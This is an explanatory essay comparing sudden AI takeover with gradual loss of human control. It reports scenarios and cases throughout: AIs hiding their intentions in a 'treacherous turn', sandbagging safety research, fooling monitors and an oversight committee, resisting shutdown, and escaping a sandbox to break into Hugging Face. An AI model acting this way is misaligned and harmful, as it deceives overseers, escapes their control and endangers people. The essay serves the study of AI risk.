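# How AI could cause an existential catastrophe: sudden takeover and gradual loss of control compared

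## What counts as an existential catastrophe caused by AI?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, and they have written scenarios, some very detailed, of how it would happen. Most of these scenarios describe either a sudden takeover by AI or a gradual loss of human control.

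A company puts an AI system to work on AI research, and within months the system is far more capable than the people who check it. It cooperates while it could still lose a conflict, then stops, and a few weeks later no government can do anything about it.

Humanity could also lose control gradually. Over twenty years, firms, ministries and armies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems do the work better and for less money. A parliament might then vote to take some of those decisions back, but the vote would have no effect.

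The company's story is a sudden takeover. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals people would reject come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. The takeover is sudden if it is over within hours to months, with little time to respond once anyone can see it. The parliament's story is a gradual loss of control, in which human influence shrinks over years with no single moment of seizure. A gradual loss of control can also end in an AI takeover, but it doesn't have to. In the version that researchers call gradual disempowerment, economies, cultures and states stop depending on people and so stop serving them, even though every AI may be doing what its owner wants.

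### The three endpoints

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later writers start from this definition. Many terrible events do not meet it. Bostrom gives the example of a world war fought with conventional weapons, from which humanity could eventually recover even though many of the victims never would.

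Whether a catastrophe is existential depends more on its permanence than on the number of dead. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom plots world population over a century and observes that the two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu barely show on the graph. He then borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw a bigger difference between the two wars than between peace and the 99 percent war, though most people see the reverse. His reason was that only killing everyone cuts off all the history that could still have followed, on a planet that should stay habitable for another billion years.

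Toby Ord, another philosopher, describes existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the loss of humanity's potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or an unrecoverable dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, work with a similar list fitted to AI:

- Extinction. No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would fall short of this.
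- Irreversible collapse of civilization. People survive but can never rebuild. Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, imagined a ruined environment that leaves humans as foragers forever. Bostrom would expect survivors to rebuild in the end even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who proposes this ending owes an account of why they would not.
- Permanent disempowerment. People may be numerous and even rich, but they have lost meaningful influence over where civilization goes, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

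Disempowerment is the contentious case. Few would dispute that losing the future to a global totalitarian regime, Ord's "world in chains", is a catastrophe, but disempowered humans could live comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that calling disempowerment existential takes a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter, and they reserve the label for a loss of influence that is both extensive and permanent. Someone who thinks humans lose nothing important when they are well cared for but have no say will find many of the gradual scenarios sad but not existential. The sudden scenarios depend less on this question because more of them end with everyone dead.

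AI also complicates the definitions in a way that asteroids do not. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, and an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would arguably fit that description. Whether the result was a catastrophe would then depend on the new civilization's value. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as existential because they explicitly assume that humanity's prospects would end with the species, and they accept that an analyst who believes in worthy successors would have to reclassify it. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives another reason not to define the term simply as extinction, which is that physics guarantees humanity will die out eventually, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it comes early.

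How fast the loss comes is a separate matter from where it ends. Bostrom's 2002 paper already distinguished "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, from "whimpers", in which a civilization drifts irrevocably away from the things people value. Sienicki and Sienicki put a related division into a formula, which in words is:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome with no catastrophe)

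"Catastrophe" here means a civilization-scale disaster. Gradual disempowerment can reach its endpoint without such a disaster, so it belongs in the last term. An analyst who looks only for disasters treats that term as zero, perhaps without noticing.

### Terms the stories share

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. It does not have to be hostile or conscious. In Bostrom's early example, someone tells a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person.

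A real but far smaller case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped, coordinated over unauthorized message boards, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company traced this to four kinds of misalignment: gaming the measure of success, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and picking up goals from one another. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted in the article, objected that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails, and let it continue after the warning signs. His objection is fair as a point about blame, but the agents were still doing things that nobody had asked them to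 do.

One source of misalignment is the use of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as reported crime for actual crime. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by making complaints harder to file, and a system that learns only from the number gets the same feedback for the same drop either way. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how gaps between proxies and what people want could lead to a gradual loss of control.

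Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Programs that play the board game Go are the closest thing to a preview. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Ke Jie, one of the strongest human players ever, called the program AlphaGo Master a "God of Go". A superintelligence would have a similar lead over humans in science, engineering, persuasion and strategy.

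The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. If each generation of AI halved the time needed to build the next, from twelve months to six to three and so on, an endless series of generations would take only two years in total. Physical limits would interrupt the series well before then, but perhaps not before the machines had far surpassed people. If each improvement were sufficiently harder to find than the last, the time between generations would stay the same or lengthen, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

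Some of this feedback is already measurable. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that models from the developer Anthropic improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. An explosion would require more than a one-off doubling, because the speed-up would have to keep producing further speed-ups.

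A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor, whether a state, a company or an AI system, to overpower all others. The United States perhaps came as close to this as any state has in modern times from 1945 to 1949, when only it had nuclear weapons, but it still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer recover control. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People there have no other way to get the work done, and the system is powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to undo the arrangement. The point of no return could come years before any visible harm, during what feels like a period of prosperity.

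A warning shot is a smaller AI-caused harm that reveals the danger while people can still deal with it. OpenAI used the phrase for the Hugging Face break-in. The damage was limited, and the company promised stricter network restrictions and better-isolated tests, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. The incident seems to have had some effect inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that staff time on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, and that growth picked up after the incident. But Christiano pointed out in 2019 that a society good at stopping small failures early may never get the medium-sized failure that would persuade it to act.

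### What a scenario is for

A scenario can illustrate that something is possible, forecast what will happen, or test a plan. Quite a few disagreements about scenarios arise because people judge one kind by the standard of another.

Nielsen's essay uses a story about a doomsday cult that gets help from a superintelligence as an illustration. The story gives the arguments and counter-arguments a concrete case to address, and Nielsen says it is not meant to make anyone worry. It fails if one of its steps is impossible and cannot be avoided, but not merely because it is improbable.

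*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fast route to superintelligence in enough detail that people can check its dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared the scenario in November 2026 with data from inside OpenAI. He found that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete reliably had grown much more slowly from June to October than the scenario projected. If Naam is right, the scenario's timetable is probably too fast, but those data have little bearing on whether a takeover like the one it describes could happen later.

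An unlikely scenario can still be likely enough to test a plan against. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says it is unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass a full point of no return during 2027, and concludes that a plan that needs more time than that is not a good one. He also rejects plans that would fail if 2027 passed uneventfully.

No fully detailed story is likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10). Published scenarios have far more than ten details. Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", near the end of an essay arguing that the danger was real. The danger can be real even though each story is unlikely, because there are many routes to catastrophe.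 For example, if thirty mutually exclusive stories each have a 1 percent chance, there is a 30 percent chance that one of them happens.

Adding up the probabilities of different scenarios is easy to misuse. If all thirty scenarios require superintelligence, their combined probability cannot exceed the probability that somebody builds it, and describing thirty vivid variations adds no evidence about whether anybody will. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that each step in a pathway needs its own argument, because evidence that AI can cause serious harm is not evidence that the harm would spread or that nobody could recover from it. Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, complains that writing on the subject sometimes confuses plausible fiction with fact.

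### From Good to the scenarios of 2025

The worry is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good's 1965 paper supplied a mechanism and wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would, more probably than not, be built before the end of the twentieth century. Good added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), answered that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the sudden scenario in detail, describing an intelligence explosion that could give one system a decisive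 strategic advantage. Christiano, who had developed a widely used method for training AI on human feedback, replied in 2019 that failure would probably not look like that. He described two other scenarios, one in which systems chase measurable targets and one in which automated systems fail together. Several more scenarios were published in 2025, including *AI 2027*, the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Christiano has since moved towards the faster scenarios, and by Mowshowitz's account warned in November 2026 that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

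As of December 2026, AI agents, programs that work through long tasks using tools such as a code editor, do much of their work without help. At OpenAI, they completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They are weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

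## How could a single AI take over suddenly?

The classic story of a sudden takeover starts with an AI that is good enough at AI research to improve itself on its own. Bostrom described what might happen next in his 2014 book, and most later versions follow his outline.

### Bostrom's four phases

Katja Grace summarizes the outline in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book:

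1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own design. People do most of the improving at first, and the AI helps more and more.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, which sets off an intelligence explosion. It also acquires abilities it lacked, so a system that began with a talent for AI research could teach itself persuasion or strategy.
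3. Covert preparation. The AI works out a long-term plan, hides its intentions from programmers who might shut it down, and escapes their control if it needs to.
4. Overt implementation. The AI no longer needs to hide. It may begin by killing people to remove opposition.

The AI's makers fail to respond because the second phase is so quick. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of further progress. While people supply the effort, the AI's ability rises at a fairly steady rate. Past a crossover point, the AI contributes more than they do, and every gain in its ability adds to the effort. Growth then becomes exponential unless the difficulty rises too. Bostrom expected exponential growth, partly because a new AI could absorb existing knowledge and hardware. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he thought a fast or moderate rise to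 superintelligence was more likely than a slow one, meaning one that takes decades or longer.

The AI would then have what Bostrom calls superpowers. He lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. For example, an AI has the hacking superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than everyone else in the world put together.

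The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that intelligence brings so much power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans dominant. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great power over it. The human case is hard to interpret because people owe their dominance to thousands of years of accumulated knowledge as well as to their brains. But an AI that has learned from human writing starts with much of that knowledge, so it would not have to spend as long building it up as early humans did.

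### The treacherous turn

A sudden takeover is hard to guard against if the AI prepares covertly. Bostrom argued that testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well would not be a reliable safeguard, because an AI with goals its makers would reject has every reason to behave well in order to be released. He called its later switch the treacherous turn. In this scenario, the AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

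A treacherous turn does not require a plan to deceive from the start. *Treacherous Turn*, a short article on the idea, points out that a weak agent may honestly prefer trade and cooperation because they get it the most, but past a certain level of ability it can get more by force. Bostrom also imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving good answers and earning money, until it is intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

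Taken at face value, the idea implies that no record of good behavior could ever clear an AI. How strong the evidence from a clean record is depends on how good a misaligned AI would be at pretending. Suppose a misaligned AI had a 10 percent chance of slipping up on each test, independent of the others, while a well-aligned AI never slipped up. Someone who initially thought misalignment was 50 percent likely would lower that to about 11 percent after twenty clean tests. If the misaligned AI never slipped up either, the estimate would stay at 50 percent however many tests the AI passed. Tests are therefore most useful if AI systems go through a clumsy stage in which they try to deceive people and fail. A slow rise in ability would give developers years to catch these attempts, but in the fast rise Bostrom describes, AI systems might get past that stage in a weekend.

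### Why almost any goal could favor seizing power

A sudden takeover also requires the AI to have some reason to want power. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), Gregor Betz set out Bostrom's central argument premise by premise. One premise is that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Another is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that you can infer very little about what a system wants from how capable it is. Under this thesis, a brilliant machine could care about paperclips.

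Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things along the way, a claim he calls instrumental convergence. In *Superintelligence* he writes that an AI with the final goal of making paperclips would in many situations have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to remove threats to itself. So would an AI that wanted to prove theorems or cure a disease. Each would do better with more computers and money, and none could keep working toward its goal after someone switched it off. People are a possible threat to such an AI, and they use land, energy and materials that it could put to other uses.

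The inference is weaker for some goals than for others. Suppose an AI can get a value C by cooperating and a value W by taking over, and gets nothing if a takeover attempt fails. The attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is above C/W. For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, a planet is worth so much more than a factory that even a tiny chance of success would be enough. An AI that can get 99 percent of what it wants by cooperating would need better than a 99 percent chance. Even a modest goal gives an AI some reason to guard against being switched off early, but the gain is so small that it would have to be almost certain of winning, as a superintelligence might well be.

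An AI might also care about its own conduct. If it wants to avoid deceiving or coercing anyone, taking over would conflict with that goal. Or it might have no final goal in Bostrom's sense, only a collection of habits that different situations bring out. The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals, not how likely this is. Informal versions of the argument often conclude that it would have them, which requires a further claim about what training produces.

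### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim in the first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and illustrate it with a story in the second. The AI in the story, Sable, belongs to a company called Galvanic. It has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and gets smarter when it runs on more machines at once. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. The video channel AI in Context, which made its own version of the story, collects this passage and others in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

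Sable already has drives that nobody intended. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that training it to succeed at hard problems has also taught it to pursue knowledge and skill, test the limits of every problem and never waste a scarce resource. Galvanic has trained it not to escape, using methods that worked on earlier models. But during the long run, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that a safeguard no longer detects the thoughts it should stop.

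Sable is still weak, so it behaves. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when the book came out, but that would draw attention. Instead, it solves a few of the other problems in a way that leads Galvanic's next round of training to strengthen the traits Sable wants to keep.

Galvanic then releases a smaller version to the public. Copies of it find one another and set up an instance of Sable that nobody monitors. This Sable gathers money, computers and human helpers, some of whom consider it their boyfriend, and quietly holds back rival companies. It does not try to kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the data centers running. It also puts off improving itself to superintelligence, because it is unsure that the improved version would share its goals.

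To get the computing power to solve it, Sable causes a pandemic. People turn to AI for treatments and to replace lost workers, and they hand over the chips Sable needs. Once Sable is superintelligent and has machines to do its physical work, it no longer needs people. It kills them, or they die as a side effect of its industry.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say they chose the opening because it was plausible and easy to write. They set the story close to the present for the same reason. They made Sable's expansion slow so that readers could follow it. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they add that Galvanic could just have told Sable to improve itself, in which case the story might have jumped almost straight to the end.

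*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does predict the ending, which its website calls an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". It argues that almost every path leads there, and sketches three other openings. In one, researchers find a much better way for AI to learn. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody has the missing idea. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and on an ordinary day the AIs become able to cut humans out if they try.

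The authors say the book's case rests on its general arguments, so the Sable story isn't evidence for it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the arguments aren't evidence either. They expected the book to be full of reasons to believe its title, and found vague theory, parables and a long piece of fiction. It seems unfair to blame an illustration for proving nothing, but the prediction is hard to falsify. If nearly every path ends the same way, very little that happens before the end can count against it. People can still check the premises, such as whether training gives AI systems unintended drives and whether the systems hide them.

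A more specific complaint is about the parallel scaling that makes Sable so much smarter overnight. No current AI works that way, and the invention conveniently gives one system a lead over all the others. The takeover plot still works without it in AI in Context's 40-minute video, where Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much like a scaled-up version of today's language models. But an AI that reasons in words leaves its developer much more to read, so Galvanic has a better chance of catching Sable in the video.

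### One crucial capability

While preparing, Sable builds a narrower version of itself that specializes in biomedicine and follows orders. Kaj Sotala, who has written about different routes to an AI takeover, has argued that such a narrow AI might be dangerous even without a superintelligence behind it. He reasons that people worry about superintelligence because by definition it has every ability a takeover would need, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as much of a threat, even if it were mediocre at everything else. His main candidates for these abilities are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He adds that enormous damage does not require superhuman ability, because a person of ordinary intelligence in charge of a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

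If Sotala is right, an AI could be dangerous even if no machine ever leads in every dimension of intelligence. But his argument supports a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Sotala's "major strategic advantage" is enough power to cause a catastrophe with ten million deaths or more, and a decisive strategic advantage takes far more power. An AI that is good only at destruction could not govern what was left or keep its own power supply going. Sotala answers that such a catastrophe could still become existential by weakening the institutions that would have to contain the next AI. Bostrom also thought that a few narrow strengths might be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, but he was describing a patient agent with no opponents, whereas a newly escaped AI would face opposition from about eight billion people.

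### Experiments, factories and mistakes

Even a brilliant AI has to deal with the physical world, which does not speed up when the AI thinks faster. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin expects the industry to create real minds eventually, but she doubts that they could master the physical world without interacting with it. She is willing to bet that no version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, will replace laboratory experiments.

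Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would have to run some experiments, but they think the delay would hardly matter because the AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, a project that needs eight years of thought and two years of waiting for results would take about seven hours of thought, but still two years of waiting. To finish in weeks, the AI would have to need far fewer experiments or run many of them at once. The disagreement is therefore about how much a very good mind can work out from existing data.

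AlphaFold is evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold is far short of superintelligence and now predicts it well. But it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* also describes algae as tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, so fast-growing machinery on a very small scale is clearly possible. But algae evolved through a few billion years of trial and error, and the paper concedes that physical possibility does not prove that engineers can build something.

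Factories and power stations present a similar problem, since an AI that killed the people who maintain them too early would also stop running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects any such dependence on people to be brief. Its *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that people will already have handed much of their infrastructure to AI, and that the AI could get people to build the rest by paying or tricking them. That seems plausible in a world full of robots, but if there were few, the AI would have to build an industrial base in secret or during a war, and the takeover might no longer be sudden.

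A superintelligence would also make mistakes, especially when it tried something new and had no earlier failures to learn from. Defenders of the takeover story reply that humans make mistakes too, such as the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and still win any conflict with chimpanzees. That is a good answer for an AI that is already far ahead, but not for one still preparing in secret, because a single visible mistake could lead its makers to shut it down. An AI powerful enough to reshape the world could also destroy it by accident.

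### Rivals and defenders

A single AI could take over more easily if no other AI were nearly as capable. In a 2008 online debate about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought one system might get far ahead of the rest of the world, while the economist Robin Hanson expected progress to come from many places at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares still think a gap is likely. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* they note that AlphaGo and ChatGPT each had basically no equals when they were released, and they compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones in one reactor and 1.02 in another, then after a hundred rounds a thousand neutrons become about 130 in the first and more than 7,000 in the second. Two nearly equal AIs could likewise have very different effects if a threshold lay between them. The arithmetic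 is right, but whether AI has such a threshold is disputed. ChatGPT's competitors caught up with it, and a short lead is decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible before it ends.

One AI is more likely to get far ahead of its rivals if superintelligence requires a new idea. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that it exists. The paper expects an AI built around this core to need surprisingly little computing power to train. A small group could then overtake the largest companies without much warning. If today's methods lead all the way to superintelligence instead, each step will probably be very expensive, and several rivals may get there at about the same time.

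Having several strong AIs might not protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could cooperate with one another at humanity's expense, which would leave people no better off than with one. The AI in Bostrom's scenario waits until it cannot lose, but Sotala argues that an AI that expects a rival to move first weakens its position by waiting, so it might attack while its chances are still poor. People would be more likely to defeat such an attack, but they might lose hundreds of millions of lives doing it.

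Defenders could use the time before any of this to strengthen computer security and make dangerous biological materials harder to obtain. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* welcomes such measures but doubts that they would stop a superintelligence, which could always look for a route that nobody had blocked. It also argues that any AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would itself be dangerous. The same defenses look much more useful against Sotala's narrower AI, or against Sable in its early months, because neither could count on finding another way in.

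### Would training produce goals like these?

Today's chatbots can discuss almost anything and mostly do what people ask, whereas early writers on the subject worried that a machine would take its instructions far too literally. Soares explained on the Clearer Thinking podcast why this does not reassure him, using the book's analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever led to more descendants, but it gave people hunger, lust and a taste for status rather than a wish to spread their genes. Those drives produced plenty of children for most of history, but contraception then let people have sex without having children. Training might similarly give an AI drives that lead to helpful behavior while its options are limited, but to different behavior once it has more options.

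The analogy with evolution is limited because developers can choose what an AI learns from, examine it and retrain it, while evolution had no foresight and could not stop to correct its results. But this control may not prevent a treacherous turn, because retraining an AI that can tell it is being tested may only teach it to pass the tests.

The prediction that everyone dies also depends on the AI's goals being wrong in a particular way. Soares says that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends. An AI that has learned from human writing and human approval might care a little, and leaving people enough to live on would take only a small share of a planet's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humans might keep something if one of the AIs already cared about them, but they expect even small differences between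 its preferences and ours to make it prefer a world without us. An AI that cared a little could also treat people terribly. In one of the book's deliberately simple examples, a company trains a chatbot to keep its users engaged, and once the chatbot is superintelligent, it puts people in cages and makes them tell it how much they are enjoying the conversation.

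## How could AIs take over after companies and governments have come to rely on them?

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, has to gather computers, money and helpers without its makers noticing. In *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people give the AI these things. A company lets it run research and security, officials come to depend on its advice, and armies adopt the weapons it designs. The AI kills almost everyone about two and a half years after people lose any real chance of stopping it.

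### Automated research and the race with China

The fictional company in the story, OpenBrain, focuses on building AIs that speed up AI research, because it wants to stay ahead of its American competitors and of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. Kokotajlo and colleagues track this speedup with a research multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

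| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, still improving | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

Agent-3 codes better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. Research in March is still only four times as fast, because extra coding helps less and less when other work, such as choosing and running experiments, becomes the bottleneck. This multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

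In 2027, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, which makes the AI more capable but prevents staff from reading its reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if AIs at this stage still reasoned mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more optimistic. OpenBrain also trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a few subjects where answers are easy to check, the training rewards claims that look honest whether or not they are, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. It ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It sees OpenBrain's rules as constraints on these goals, much as a profit-minded chief executive sees regulations.

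Meanwhile, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. In September DeepCent is just two months behind, though it has only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies together. Whenever somebody at OpenBrain proposes slowing down, somebody else can answer that China would then take the lead.

### The vote on Agent-4

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is going to ask its AI, Agent-4, to design the next one, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. This is a better option than trying to escape, which somebody would probably notice. In the meantime, Agent-4 does its job well, except for the small part of its safety research that might expose it.

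The copies of Agent-3 that monitor Agent-4 notice that it gets better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team asks the company to go back to Agent-3 while it investigates. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with members from both the company and the government. The committee splits six to four, and *AI 2027* has one ending for each way the vote could go.

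In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would lead the committee to trust it or stop it, and supplies only the evidence that builds trust. Soon senior officials are talking to it for hours a day. China's leader, frightened by signs that the AIs are misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

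*AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup then, but people might still switch it off. It cares much more about certainty than speed, since waiting a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it could get from space. So it waits while people keep making it stronger. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both governments let AIs plan and direct new industrial zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

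In 2029 the two countries make peace and agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it actually serves the AIs that designed it. People have cures for most diseases and a generous income, and the alignment problem seems solved to most of them. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and uses drones to find the survivors.

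In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate and brings in dozens of outside researchers. When they question the copies separately, the copies tell contradictory lies, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English and speeds up research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but staff can read its reasoning and learn from it how to train successors with the goals they intend.

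To protect its lead, the US government merges the other big American projects into OpenBrain, giving it half the world's AI computing power. The American AI makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned and betrays the Chinese government in return for a share of outer space. War is averted, poverty ends, and around 2030 a bloodless coup in China leads to elections. Most countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

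Humanity survives in this ending, but the AIs answer to the Oversight Committee, which consists of the President, a few other officials and five to ten technology executives. The committee lets the 2028 election go ahead more or less fairly. Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that the committee would then give up its power to Congress, but also that it would keep that power forever. They do not recommend this path, and they think it is optimistic about how well the technical work would go.

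### What the AI no longer has to do

An AI that people trust can take over with less ability than Sable needs. It is already in charge of security at data centers, so it doesn't have to break into them. It also doesn't have to build robots in secret, which is one of the harder parts of a sudden takeover. If an army had given AI control of enough of its weapons, even an AI well short of superintelligence might win. Agent-5 is superhuman, but in the first months it mainly uses its ability to give good advice and win arguments in meetings.

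But this kind of takeover requires many people to make bad decisions. The committee has to keep Agent-4, give Agent-5 more autonomy and miss the chance to pause. Generals have to take people out of the loop, and two governments have to accept the same replacement AI and later let robots spread into land where people live. If each of these six decisions independently had an even chance of going wrong, all six would go wrong less than 2 percent of the time. If the first mistake raised the chance of each later one to 90 percent, all six would go wrong about 30 percent of the time.

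The second calculation is closer to the story, because after the vote Agent-5 advises the people who make every later decision. So the early decisions matter by far the most, and the story depends heavily on what people notice while the AI is still fairly weak. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4.

The race ending has features of both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control. People come to rely on AI over several years, and most of the deaths occur within hours. Anyone watching for a sudden seizure of power would see nothing wrong in 2028 or 2029. By then, people who had predicted disaster would have been wrong several times, and in the story they are mocked for it.

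### When several AIs compete

OpenBrain's lead over other American companies simplifies the plot of *AI 2027*. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026), Steven Veld keeps its dates but gives OpenBrain two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind. He also assumes that Agent-4 would resist being shut down.

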